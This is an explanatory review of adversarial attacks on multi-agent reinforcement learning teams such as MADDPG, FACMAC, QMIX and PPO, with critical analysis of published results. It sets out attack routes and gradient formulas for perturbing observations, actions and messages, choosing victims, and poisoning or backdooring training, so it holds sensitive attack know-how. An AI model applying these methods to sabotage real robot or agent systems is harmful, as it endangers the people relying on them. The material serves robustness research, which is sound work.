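# Adversarial attacks on multi-agent deep reinforcement learning: DDPG, MADDPG and PPO as victims, and how attacks transfer between algorithms

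## What are DDPG, MADDPG and PPO, and where can an attacker reach them?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners into one environment as teammates, opponents or both. An adversarial attack on such a system is deliberate interference that makes the agents fail at a task they would otherwise do well. The attacker may change what the agents observe or do, choose which other agents they encounter, or corrupt the experience they learn from. The victim is the agent, team or learning process that the attacker wants to harm.

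DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), MADDPG (its multi-agent version) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are training algorithms from 2015 to 2017. All three train actor networks, which turn an agent's observation into an action or a distribution over actions, and critic networks, which estimate future reward. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, and after training the agent normally runs without the critic.

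### Three predators and one prey

The usual model for several agents acting at once is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each of the N agents, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a reward function for each agent. Agent i tries to maximise its expected return

$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the partially observed version an agent does not have the state itself, only a private observation $o_i$ that depends on it. When all the agents share a single reward, researchers usually call the model a Dec-POMDP, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.

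The example here is a simple chase in which three slow predators pursue one faster prey across a plane with large obstacles. Every collision with the prey rewards the predators and penalizes the prey, so the predators cooperate with each other and compete with the prey. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested MADDPG on this task and several like it, now known as the particle environment, or MPE. In the version that *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacked, each predator's action is a list of two numbers, and its observation is a list of 16 that covers the relative positions and velocities of the other agents and the positions of the obstacles. The observation leaves out little about the present, so the main thing a predator doesn't know is what its teammates are about to do.

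Two quantities recur below. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agents keep following their current policies, which are their rules for choosing actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

### DDPG

Before DDPG, the best-known deep reinforcement learning method was DQN, the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games by estimating Q for every available action and taking the one with the highest estimate. This works when there are few actions. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dividing the range into discrete settings avoids this but quickly produces too many actions. A seven-jointed arm with only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187. *Continuous control with deep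 reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) introduced DDPG, which replaces the search with a second network, an actor μ(s) that outputs a single action directly.

The critic Q(s, a) learns by reducing the gap between its own estimate and a target built from the next step:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],\qquad y=r+\gamma\,Q'(s',\mu'(s')).$$

Here s′ is the next state, and Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the two networks, which keep the target from shifting every time the critic does. The actor, with weights θ, then follows the critic uphill:

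$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu(s)\big].$$

The first factor gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the estimated reward, and the second converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights. An attacker who has both networks can follow the same gradient in the opposite direction to lower the estimated reward, and many of the strongest attacks work this way.

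DDPG learns from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). Lillicrap and colleagues kept a million transitions and trained on small random samples of them, so a single corrupted record can influence learning long after it is stored. During training, DDPG adds random noise to the actions to explore. Without that noise the actor is deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same action.

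### MADDPG

The simplest way to train the three predators is to give each its own copy of DDPG and let it treat the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so predator 1's environment keeps changing for reasons unrelated to predator 1, and the old records in its buffer describe teammates who no longer behave that way. Lowe and colleagues also proved that ordinary policy-gradient learning can scale badly with the number of agents. In a game where N agents each pick one of two actions and earn a reward only if all the picks match, the chance that a one-sample gradient estimate points in a useful direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5^N.

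MADDPG gives each agent i a centralised critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)$, which takes in the actions of all the agents along with some state information **x**, in the simplest case everyone's observations joined end to end. Once every action is an input, the probabilities for the next state no longer depend on which policies produced those actions, and the problem stands still again. The updates are DDPG's with the wider critic put in:

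$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\big],$$

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\dots,a_N')\quad\text{with } a_k'=\mu_k'(o_k').$$

The actor $\mu_i$ still takes only agent i's own observation, so after training the operator can discard the critics, and each predator acts on its own 16-number observation. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards may conflict, and the prey can learn by the same rule as the predators.

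In the original 2017 tests, MADDPG predators hit DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators hit MADDPG prey 10.3 times. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is "no longer widely used", although many other methods now use a centralised critic. Attack researchers have been slower to stop using MADDPG, and Guo and colleagues still chose it as a victim in 2025. A fair amount of the evidence about multi-agent attacks therefore concerns an algorithm that practitioners have largely stopped using.

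### PPO, IPPO and MAPPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, took a different route. PPO's actor is stochastic: it outputs a distribution π(a|s), and the agent draws its action from that. In their robot tasks the network produced the mean of a bell curve for each component of the action. (After training, an operator may keep sampling or just take the most likely action, and attack papers do not always make clear which the victim did.)

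The critic estimates V(s), with no action among its inputs. Its job is to supply a baseline. From the one-step errors $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ the algorithm builds an advantage estimate

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,$$

which is positive when an action turned out better than the baseline. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate looks. The actor should make such actions more likely, but not by too much at once. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

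$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

The width κ is typically 0.2. Schulman and colleagues write it as ε, which has another meaning in attack papers. At this value, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further, but because of the minimum, changes that lower the objective still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 and the same method without any limit scored −0.39. PPO has no replay buffer. It collects a fresh batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it several times and then discards it.

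Many researchers long believed PPO was too data-inefficient for multi-agent tasks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested two variants that differ only in the critic's input. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's critic receives the same local observation as its actor. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic also receives global information, which agents don't need when acting because the critic is used only in training. Both variants matched or beat older methods on most tasks, and the gap between them was often small. MAPPO's centralised critic estimates state values and takes no actions as input, so unlike MADDPG's critic, it has no gradient with respect to actions for an attacker to follow.

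In that work, Yu and colleagues had agents with identical observation and action spaces share one set of weights. Three predators trained this way are three copies of one actor, so an attacker who obtains one copy has the policy of all three.

### QMIX and FACMAC

Much of the evidence comes from two other algorithms for cooperative teams. One of them, QMIX, is value-based. Each agent has a Q-network that scores its discrete actions from its local observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. During training, a mixing network with access to the global state combines the agents' scores into one value for the whole team.

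FACMAC combines that mixing idea with MADDPG's deterministic actors, so it can handle continuous actions. Each agent has a local critic $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$, and a mixing network combines the local values and the global state into a single $Q_{tot}$. All the actors train on $Q_{tot}$.

### Where the attacker can get in

In *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) surveyed 57 papers on attacks and defences and found five ways an attacker can reach a running system. All five are easy to locate in the chase.

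The attacker can alter observations. Predator 2's sensor readings pass through some channel before they reach its actor, and a small change there makes the prey seem slightly further left than it is. The game still continues from the true state.

Two of the five routes use messages. The predators in the basic chase exchange no messages, but another particle task depends on them. In that task, a speaker knows the colour of the target landmark and sends a signal to a listener, who must reach the landmark but does not know its colour. An attacker can alter that signal in transit, or act as an agent with a legitimate channel and send misleading messages of its own.

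The fourth route is the action itself. Predator 2 observes everything correctly and its actor outputs a push to the left, but the attacker changes the command before it reaches the motors.

Finally, an attacker can use the behaviour of other agents, which Standen and colleagues list as "natural adversarial examples". For example, the attacker might control the prey and train it to move in ways that the predators handle badly. A policy trained to make a fixed victim fail through ordinary actions in the shared environment is an adversarial policy. If the attacker controls one of the predators instead, that predator is a compromised teammate. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues argue in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour is often the only realistic way to attack. A pedestrian cannot add noise to chosen pixels in a car's camera, but can do something odd in front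 of it. They cite network attacks such as hijacking and impersonation as ways to take over a teammate.

The last two routes overlap. An attacker who can replace predator 2's action with any other at every step has effectively compromised that teammate. In practice, a limit on the size of the change separates the two routes.

The behavioural route is easier than it looks because operators commonly freeze an agent's weights before deployment, partly so that they can validate the version they ship. Against frozen opponents or teammates, the Markov game reduces to an ordinary single-agent learning problem for the attacker, who can then use standard algorithms. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained some of their attacking policies with DDPG.

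All of these attacks happen after training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from attacks during training, in which the attacker tampers with the data. Poisoning means corrupting the rewards, actions or observations so that the agents learn a bad policy. In the chase, the attacker might reverse the reward for some of the collisions. With the same kind of access, an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is subtler. The predators hunt normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular movement by the prey, and then stop hunting.

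### What the attacker knows and how much may change

A white-box attacker has the victim's network weights, and a black-box attacker does not, though the exact definitions vary between papers. In Liu and colleagues' definition, a white-box attacker may also know the reward function, the transition probabilities and every agent's policy. Their black-box attacker watches the team play and trains models, called surrogates, to imitate it. Standen and colleagues add attackers with no information, who can do little more than inject noise.

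For actor-critic victims, white-box access can mean access to the actor alone or to both the actor and the critic. Someone who steals a deployed predator robot gets its actor, but the critic may never have left the machine it was trained on. Guo and colleagues' attack uses both, so it assumes an intruder with access to the developer's files as well as the robot, and its results are an upper bound on what a thief with only the actor could achieve.

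The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For a predator with observation o, the attacker picks a change δ with

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

and the actor receives o + δ. Budgets for actions have the same form. The choice of norm p matters more than it may seem. Under the maximum norm no single number may move by more than ε, but all 16 may move at once, and the Euclidean length of the change can then reach √16 = 4 times ε. Two papers with the same ε and different norms have not allowed the same attack. Units matter as well, since a change of 0.1 in a position and 0.1 in a velocity are different things.

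Behavioural attacks have no such ε, since the attacker's agent can do whatever the rules permit. The natural limits are how many agents the attacker controls and for how many steps. For poisoning, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the size of an attack as the number of actions changed plus the absolute size of every reward change, summed over agents, steps and episodes.

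### Test environments and measures

Besides the chase, two particle tasks come up often. In cooperative navigation, the agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. In physical deception, they must reach a target landmark while hiding from an adversary which landmark it is. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), teams of units with discrete actions fight small battles. QMIX and MAPPO are usually tested there. Work on DDPG and PPO as single agents often uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot bodies.

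Researchers measure damage by the fall in team reward, the win rate in StarCraft, or the catch rate in the chase, which usually means collisions per episode. Win rates and catch rates are fairly easy to interpret. Percentage falls in reward are harder to interpret because they depend on where zero is set. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the percentage without changing the agents' behaviour.

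A fair comparison between algorithms also needs victims that perform about equally well before the attack. On one hard StarCraft map, where six units face eight, Yu and colleagues measured a median win rate of 88.3% for MAPPO and 9.4% for QMIX. An attack there could lower QMIX's win rate by at most 9.4 percentage points, however fragile the algorithm was.

### Whom to attack, and when

Formally, attacking a team is the same problem as attacking a single agent, only larger. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats several victims as one victim whose action combines all their actions, and its results for a single victim carry over unchanged.

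If an attacker can target any subset of N agents at each of L steps, there are 2^N choices per step and 2^(L·N) patterns of whom to attack and when. Over 25 steps, a single agent gives 2²⁵ patterns, about 34 million, and three predators give 2⁷⁵, roughly 4 × 10²². These counts don't include the choice of what to change in each attack. Liu and colleagues list this growth as one of the differences between attacking teams and attacking single agents.

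Attackers don't try every possible set of victims. Guo and colleagues pick victims at random at each step. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) instead assigns each agent a yes-or-no variable, uses gradient steps to approximate the best setting, and keeps the perturbations only for the highest-scoring agents.

*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that picking the best k agents to attack is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in manageable time as the team grows. The proof builds a game in which each agent keeps a set of items working, and attacking the agent disables the whole set. The attacker wants the k agents whose sets together contain the most items, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Agents whose sets overlap make a poor pair of targets because the second attack partly repeats the first.

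The result concerns the worst case and the exact optimum, so it does not rule out a fast method that finds a good enough group. There are only seven groups to try with three predators, but about 17 trillion when choosing ten agents out of a hundred. Overlap between agents can also have the opposite effect from the one in the proof. If one agent can stand in for another, disabling only one of them does little, so a method that tests agents one at a time would miss the pair even though disabling both does a great deal.

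## How do small changes to observations, messages or actions disrupt a trained team?

A perturbation attack changes a few of the numbers that go into or come out of the trained networks, but not the networks themselves. Suppose an attacker can change each of the 16 numbers in predator 2's observation by at most 0.02. An attacker who has the weights can use the same gradients that trained the predator to work out which numbers to raise and which to lower.

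### The gradient through the actor and the critic

Take a single DDPG agent first. The attacker changes its observation from s to s + δ, the actor outputs μ(s + δ), and the game carries on from the true state s. The critic's estimate of the return is then

$$J(\delta)=Q\big(s,\mu(s+\delta)\big),$$

and the attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes J smallest. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta J=\Big(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial s}\Big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s+\delta)},$$

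with the actor's derivative taken at s + δ. The factor on the right comes from the critic and gives the direction in which the action would have to move to change the estimated return. The matrix on the left comes from the actor and converts that direction into changes in the observation. For a predator it has 16 rows and two columns. This is the calculation that trains the actor, except that it ends at the observation instead of at the weights.

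Call the gradient at δ = 0 g. For small changes J(δ) ≈ J(0) + g·δ, and under the maximum norm this sum is smallest when every entry moves by the full budget against the sign of its gradient:

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers took over from work on image classifiers. It needs one gradient, and it predicts a fall in J of ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. The prediction fails if the networks bend much within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size η, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the budget:

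$$\delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_k-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(\delta_k)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

Against MADDPG, the attacker uses $Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)$ instead and backpropagates only through the actors whose observations the attacker can change. An attacker who changes actions directly can skip the actor and move the actions against $\nabla_a Q$.

In this derivation, the gradient at δ = 0 becomes less informative as the actor learns, because training pushes the actor towards the action with the highest Q, and $\nabla_a Q$ is zero at a peak. FGSM still takes a full-sized step there, because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but the direction is close to arbitrary. If the best action lies at the edge of the allowed range, $\nabla_a Q$ need not be zero. However, an actor that squashes its output into a fixed range is nearly flat there, so the other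 factor in the gradient, the derivative of the actor's output with respect to its input, shrinks.

Near a peak of Q, the effect of changing the action depends mainly on the curvature. Moving the action in almost any direction lowers Q, and moving it further lowers Q more. An attacker can therefore do reasonably well by ignoring the critic and pushing the action as far as possible from the one the agent would have taken. Against PPO, the attacker has little choice but to do this, because PPO's critic does not provide $\nabla_a Q$.

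### Choosing the harmful action first

Changing an agent's action does not always harm the team. For example, a predator that goes left round an obstacle instead of right may arrive just as soon. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the attack into two steps. They attacked a QMIX team, so their result concerns a value-based method with discrete actions. QMIX learns to estimate the team's value on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when one of them doesn't.

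The team had five StarCraft units: two Stalkers and three Zealots. Lin and colleagues first froze the team's networks, took control of one Stalker and trained a DQN to choose its actions to minimise the team's reward. They then returned control to the Stalker's own network and altered its observation, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, until that network chose the action the DQN had picked.

When the learned policy directly controlled the Stalker, the average team reward fell from 20 to 9.39 and the team won no games. The Stalker left its teammates at the start, hid until they were almost beaten and then walked up to the enemy to be killed. Random actions alone cut the reward to 11.10 and the win rate to 3.4%, so most of the damage came from depriving a team of five of one useful member. The learned policy lowered the reward by only another 1.7 points.

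Inducing those actions through the observation was harder. Plain FGSM, with no target action, left the team winning 28.7% of its games, so it did less harm than making the Stalker act at random. Targeting an action was also difficult because the gradients for different actions tended to point the same way. If the Stalker's observation shows better health, for instance, the value of every action goes up and the ranking hardly changes. Lin and colleagues therefore changed features in pairs that raised the target action's value while lowering the sum of the other actions' values, and retried with a larger step if that failed. They also penalised the DQN in training for choosing actions with a much lower value in the Stalker's own network than its top action, since those are the hardest to induce.

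Together these changes cut the reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control did (10.65), and the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. However, the perturbation was larger than "small change" suggests. The absolute changes added up to 8.33 on average, which would be only 0.09 per feature if spread evenly, but the attack concentrates them on a few features. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step at 0.1, the team still won more than 80% of its games against the versions that aimed at the learned actions.

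*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the set-up with QMIX, the same map and one Stalker as the victim. It reports that its attack lowers reward more than an FGSM attack aimed at the locally worst action, but that FGSM attack is a weaker baseline than the paired-feature attack of 2020.

### Predicting a failure with a learned model

The two-step attack needs a new adversarial policy for every victim, and the gradient attack on DDPG or MADDPG needs the critic. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* describes an attack called c-MBA that avoids both. The attacker trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, chooses a state $s_{\text{fail}}$ in which the team is doing badly, and then solves

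$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(f(s,\mu(s+\delta)),\,s_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

within the budget, where d measures distance. The gradient now runs back through f and then the actor. An attacker who has stolen a robot but not the developer's training files could do this, given enough recorded experience of the environment.

The attacker can choose the failure state using expert knowledge, such as "the body is at height zero" for a walking robot, or can find the recorded transition with the lowest reward and use the state that followed. On the simulated robots, the data-driven choice matched or beat the expert one. The attack also doesn't need a very accurate model. On a four-legged robot, attacks built on a network trained with one pass through 200,000 samples did about as much damage as attacks built on the best model, even though the network's test error was 0.79, compared with 0.33 for the best model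 and 1.24 for an untrained one.

The victims were MADDPG teams, most of them controlling a single MuJoCo body with the limbs divided among the agents. On the four-legged robot, with one leg as victim and ε = 0.05, c-MBA's reduction in reward was 66% larger than that of an adaptation of Lin and colleagues' method, and about nine times that of uniform noise. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* illustrates the mechanism with an episode that ends early when the robot flips over. One bad step can end a walking robot's run, so its mistakes can be harder to recover from than a predator's wrong turn.

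In the particle environment, c-MBA's advantage was much smaller. It did only slightly better than random noise with two agents under attack, though clearly better with three. The noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so it used only half the budget on an average entry. A fairer baseline, which was not tested, would add either +ε or −ε to every entry and so use the full budget, as FGSM does.

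*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* earlier introduced a two-step attack on single agents that uses a learned dynamics model. Attacks can also work without access to the victim's weights. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such attack was nearly as effective as a white-box attack in two StarCraft settings.

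### Which agent, and at which moment

An attacker who can reach only one or two agents has to choose which ones, and may want to change that choice during the game. c-MBA can learn this choice along with the perturbation. On a robot with six joints and one agent per joint, at ε = 0.05, the learned choice lowered the reward by 33% more than a fixed choice and by 80% more than a random choice at every step. A greedy rule, which tries every possible victim at each step and keeps the one predicted to bring the robot closest to failure, lowered the reward about as much as the fixed choice. In most of the tests, both random and greedy selection were less effective than attacking the best single victim throughout. This may be because changing victims gives each one time to recover.

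In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) search jointly for which agents to attack and which actions would hurt the team most. Each candidate lists M agents and an action for each. The attacker starts with 400 random candidates and improves them by differential evolution. To build a new candidate, it adds half the difference between two existing candidates to a third and mixes the result with the old candidate. The new candidate replaces the old one if it gives the team a lower score. A targeted observation attack then pushes the chosen agents towards the chosen actions.

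The attack depends on the score that guides its search. QMIX's own joint value has the weakness that Lin and colleagues ran into, so Zhou and Liu train a separate critic with SARSA, which learns the value of the actions agents actually take. During this training, the frozen team takes occasional random actions so that the critic also learns from the consequences of mistakes. The search needs only the critic's outputs, not its gradients, and the set of victims can change at every step without retraining.

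That version was for discrete actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to continuous actions by adding gradient information to the evolutionary search and SARSA. The paper defines critical agents as those for which a small perturbation greatly disturbs the whole system, and lets the set of critical agents change over time. It reports stronger attacks than existing methods against two training algorithms in three environments. The separate critic seems worth copying for DDPG and MADDPG, because their critics learn mostly from good actions with a little noise added, so their estimates for very bad actions are extrapolations too.

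### Altered messages

Messages are part of what the receiving agent observes, so the same gradients apply to them. The attacker just has more to choose from, because each agent may hear from many others. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, rank the messages by how strongly they affect the attack's loss L. The score of the message that agent i receives from agent j is

$$P(o_i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|,$$

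where $m_{ij,k}$ is the k-th number in the message. The attacker changes the k messages with the highest scores, picks the receiver whose chosen messages have the largest total, and attacks only when that total passes a threshold. All the victims were Q-learning agents with discrete actions, and the attacker could change each message by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. In a traffic task where up to 20 cars choose between stopping and going, an existing timing rule combined with a loss that discourages the current action changed the victim's action at every attacked step, but the team's reward fell only from −28.2 to about −29. Another attack combined a loss that favours the action the agent rates worst with the new method for choosing which message, car and moment to attack. When it intervened in about half the steps, the reward fell to −218 and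 collisions rose from 0.14 to about 18 per episode.

With only two actions, changing an agent's action has the same result under either loss, so the difference must lie largely in which agents are attacked and when. The formulas suggest why these choices differ. The gradient of the first loss almost vanishes when an agent strongly prefers one action, so it is large only at near-ties, where either choice would do. The gradient of the second is largest when the preference is strong, which is when a mistake does the most harm. Ranking the messages made no difference here, as random messages with the same loss gave −228. In a version of predator-prey with diagonal moves, ranking did help the attacker, lowering the reward from 23.2 to 19.4 at the highest attack rate.

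The Jacobian-based attacks had the greatest effect in half of the 30 scenarios, where Standen and colleagues report an average improvement of 42%. Attacks disrupted teams that shared their full observations far more than teams that had learned to send one of four short signals. Some attacks helped the victims. In a navigation task, several attacks at the lowest rate raised the reward from 1.56 without an attack to about 2. Standen and colleagues take this as evidence that the team had settled on a mediocre policy, so a forced mistake could improve its results.

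In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues attacked teams in MADDPG's own tasks by flipping bits in their 16-bit messages, using a surrogate of the team. In a predator-prey task with limited vision, learned flips lowered the number of catches. Random flips had almost no effect, however many bits they changed, because the predators could also use their own observations and meaningless messages did not mislead them much.

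### SAJA: observations and actions together

The most detailed recent test on MADDPG and FACMAC uses SAJA, an attack by Guo and colleagues that perturbs both observations and actions. At each time step, the attacker picks m victims at random and runs two gradient attacks one after the other.

The first changes the observations. Write s̃ for the perturbed state and a⁰ = μ(s) for the clean action. For 20 steps the attacker moves the victims' observations in the direction that increases

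$$L_s=-0.01\,Q(\tilde s,\mu(\tilde s))+0.99\,\|\mu(\tilde s)-a^0\|_2,$$

and clips the change to 0.02 per number. The first term rewards a low value from the critic, and the second rewards moving the action away from the clean one. The weights look lopsided, but value and distance have different units, so 0.99 does not mean 99% of the influence.

The second attack starts from the action that the deceived actor outputs and perturbs that action directly. Its loss has the same form:

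$$L_a=-0.01\,Q(\tilde s,a)+0.99\,\|a-a^0\|_2.$$

Here the attacker may change each component of the action by up to 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, again over 20 steps. The first attack uses both the actor and the critic, while the second uses only the critic, after the actor has chosen an action.

Guo and colleagues tested teams of three predators chasing one prey and six predators chasing two, with five runs of 500 episodes for each setting. For the three-predator teams, SAJA lowered the reward by 5.15 to 9.90% for FACMAC and by 2.64 to 5.44% for MADDPG, depending on how many predators it attacked. They also tried random sign noise, which adds plus or minus the full budget to every entry, and a gradient attack on states alone. The average rewards were:

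| Team and number of victims | No attack | Random noise on states | Gradient attack on states | Random noise on states and actions | SAJA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FACMAC, 1 | 194.66 | 186.11 | 189.35 | 187.50 | 184.63 |
| FACMAC, 2 | 194.66 | 183.43 | 185.41 | 183.03 | 179.62 |
| FACMAC, 3 | 194.66 | 180.58 | 189.20 | 177.22 | 175.38 |
| MADDPG, 1 | 134.59 | 130.63 | 133.50 | 130.76 | 131.04 |
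| MADDPG, 2 | 134.59 | 131.14 | 132.87 | 129.97 | 128.50 |
| MADDPG, 3 | 134.59 | 129.09 | 131.78 | 128.08 | 127.26 |

In all six rows, random noise on states did more damage than the gradient attack on states. This is odd, since the gradient attack had the same budget and used far more information.

#### Which differences survive

Rewards vary a lot between episodes, with a reported standard deviation of about 95 for FACMAC and 70 for MADDPG. Dividing these by √2500 = 50 gives the standard error of an average over 2,500 episodes, about 1.9 points for FACMAC and 1.4 for MADDPG. For the difference between two averages, the standard error is about 2.7 and 2.0 points. A gap of less than roughly 5 points for FACMAC or 4 for MADDPG could therefore be chance. This estimate assumes independent episodes and applies only to the particular trained teams. Another FACMAC team trained from a different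 random start might react differently.

By this standard, SAJA causes a real drop compared with no attack in five of the six rows. The exception is MADDPG with one victim, where the drop of 3.6 points is a little under two standard errors. FACMAC's percentage drop differs clearly from MADDPG's only when the attacker perturbs all three predators.

Random state noise is stronger than the gradient attack in all six rows, and also in the six rows for undefended six-predator teams. The difference is clear on its own in only one row, FACMAC with three victims, where it is 8.6 points. But if the two attacks were equally strong and the measurements independent, random noise would be stronger in all twelve rows only about once in 4,096 tries. The gradient attack on states therefore seems to be the weaker one here.

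SAJA doesn't clearly beat random noise with the same two budgets in any of the six rows. Its average advantage is 1.7 points, slightly less than two standard errors, and it did slightly worse than noise for MADDPG with one victim. So full-budget noise, which requires no knowledge of the networks, would have caused most of the 5 to 10% drop for FACMAC. Guo and colleagues emphasise that SAJA beat both of its halves used alone in 10 of 12 undefended settings. But among the three-predator rows, it beats both by more than two standard errors only for FACMAC with two victims.

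#### Why noise could beat the gradient

SAJA's loss is probably part of the explanation. The damage depends on Q(s, μ(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action chosen from the perturbed state s̃. SAJA's first phase instead uses Q(s̃, μ(s̃)), so its gradient contains an extra term, ∂Q/∂s. An attacker who follows that term lowers the critic's estimate, for instance by making the prey appear further away than it is, even if the predator's action stays just as good. The same substitution weakens Guo and colleagues' proof that their step-by-step attack is close to the best possible one, because the proof assumes that the critic is accurate for the true state but applies the critic to the perturbed state.

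The distance term cannot make up for this at the first step, because the attack starts at the clean observation, where the distance is zero and has no useful gradient. The critic term alone sets the direction of that step, and the distance term then tends to push further in the same direction. Starting from a random point, as c-MBA does, would avoid the problem.

The measured actions fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues plotted how far each attack moved the FACMAC team's actions. Of the four attacks that change observations, the gradient attack on states moved the actions least, less even than random state noise, although 0.99 of the weight in its loss was on moving them. SAJA moved them most. Its choice of victims may also limit it when it attacks only one or two predators, because it picks them at random at every step, a rule that did badly in the c-MBA experiments.

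In another test, on FACMAC with all three predators as victims, Guo and colleagues varied how the attacker divides the budget between states and actions. A joint attack with 0.03 on each did about as much damage as 0.08 on actions alone or 0.04 on states alone. They argue that the joint attack is stealthier because no single value changes by more than 0.03. However, it may not be harder for an operator to detect, since it disturbs two channels instead of one, and they did not test it against a detector.

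#### Defended teams

Guo and colleagues also attacked MADDPG teams trained with one of three defences (PAAD, ATLA or M3DDPG), which all expose agents to simulated attacks during training. The percentage drop under SAJA was larger for defended teams than for undefended ones in all nine comparisons. With two victims, it was 6.92% for PAAD, 4.69% for ATLA and 6.27% for M3DDPG, compared with 4.52% for no defence. Guo and colleagues conclude that better training gives the attacker more precise gradients.

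The drops alone are weak evidence for that. The largest of the nine differences between these percentages is 2.4 points, and each difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The nine differences are also not independent, because each team's three drops share one clean score. In addition, the PAAD and ATLA teams trained for four million steps, while the undefended teams trained for two million.

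A comparison with random noise supports the conclusion better. Averaged over the nine settings, SAJA lowered the reward by 4.0 points more than random noise on states and actions against the defended MADDPG teams, and by 0.7 points more against the undefended team. The difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so gradients do seem to have been more useful against these defended teams, though there was only one trained team per defence. The six-predator FACMAC teams show no such pattern, with drops of 1.8 to 4.8% for defended teams and 1.3 to 4.8% for the undefended one.

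With all three predators under attack, the PAAD team still scored higher than the undefended team (130.7 against 127.3), so its larger percentage drop doesn't mean that the operator was worse off with the defence.

#### The six-predator MADDPG team

SAJA appeared to have almost no effect on the six-predator MADDPG team. It lowered the team's reward by 2.43%, 1.63% and 0.50% with one, two and three victims respectively, whereas an effective attack should do more damage as the number of victims rises. These drops are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 points, each smaller than its standard error of about 0.9.

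The team's clean reward was 33.67, compared with 311.55 for FACMAC on the same task. Neither the attack nor random noise did measurable damage. Guo and colleagues think the low baseline gave the attack no meaningful gradient to exploit, which may be true but wouldn't explain the noise result, since random noise needs no gradient. The simpler explanation is that the team had so little coordinated hunting to disrupt that spoiling some of its moves made hardly any difference. The experiment could also have missed damage as large as the three-predator MADDPG team's. That team lost about 5%, which here would be 1.7 points, or roughly two standard errors.

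## How can an opponent's behaviour alone defeat a trained agent?

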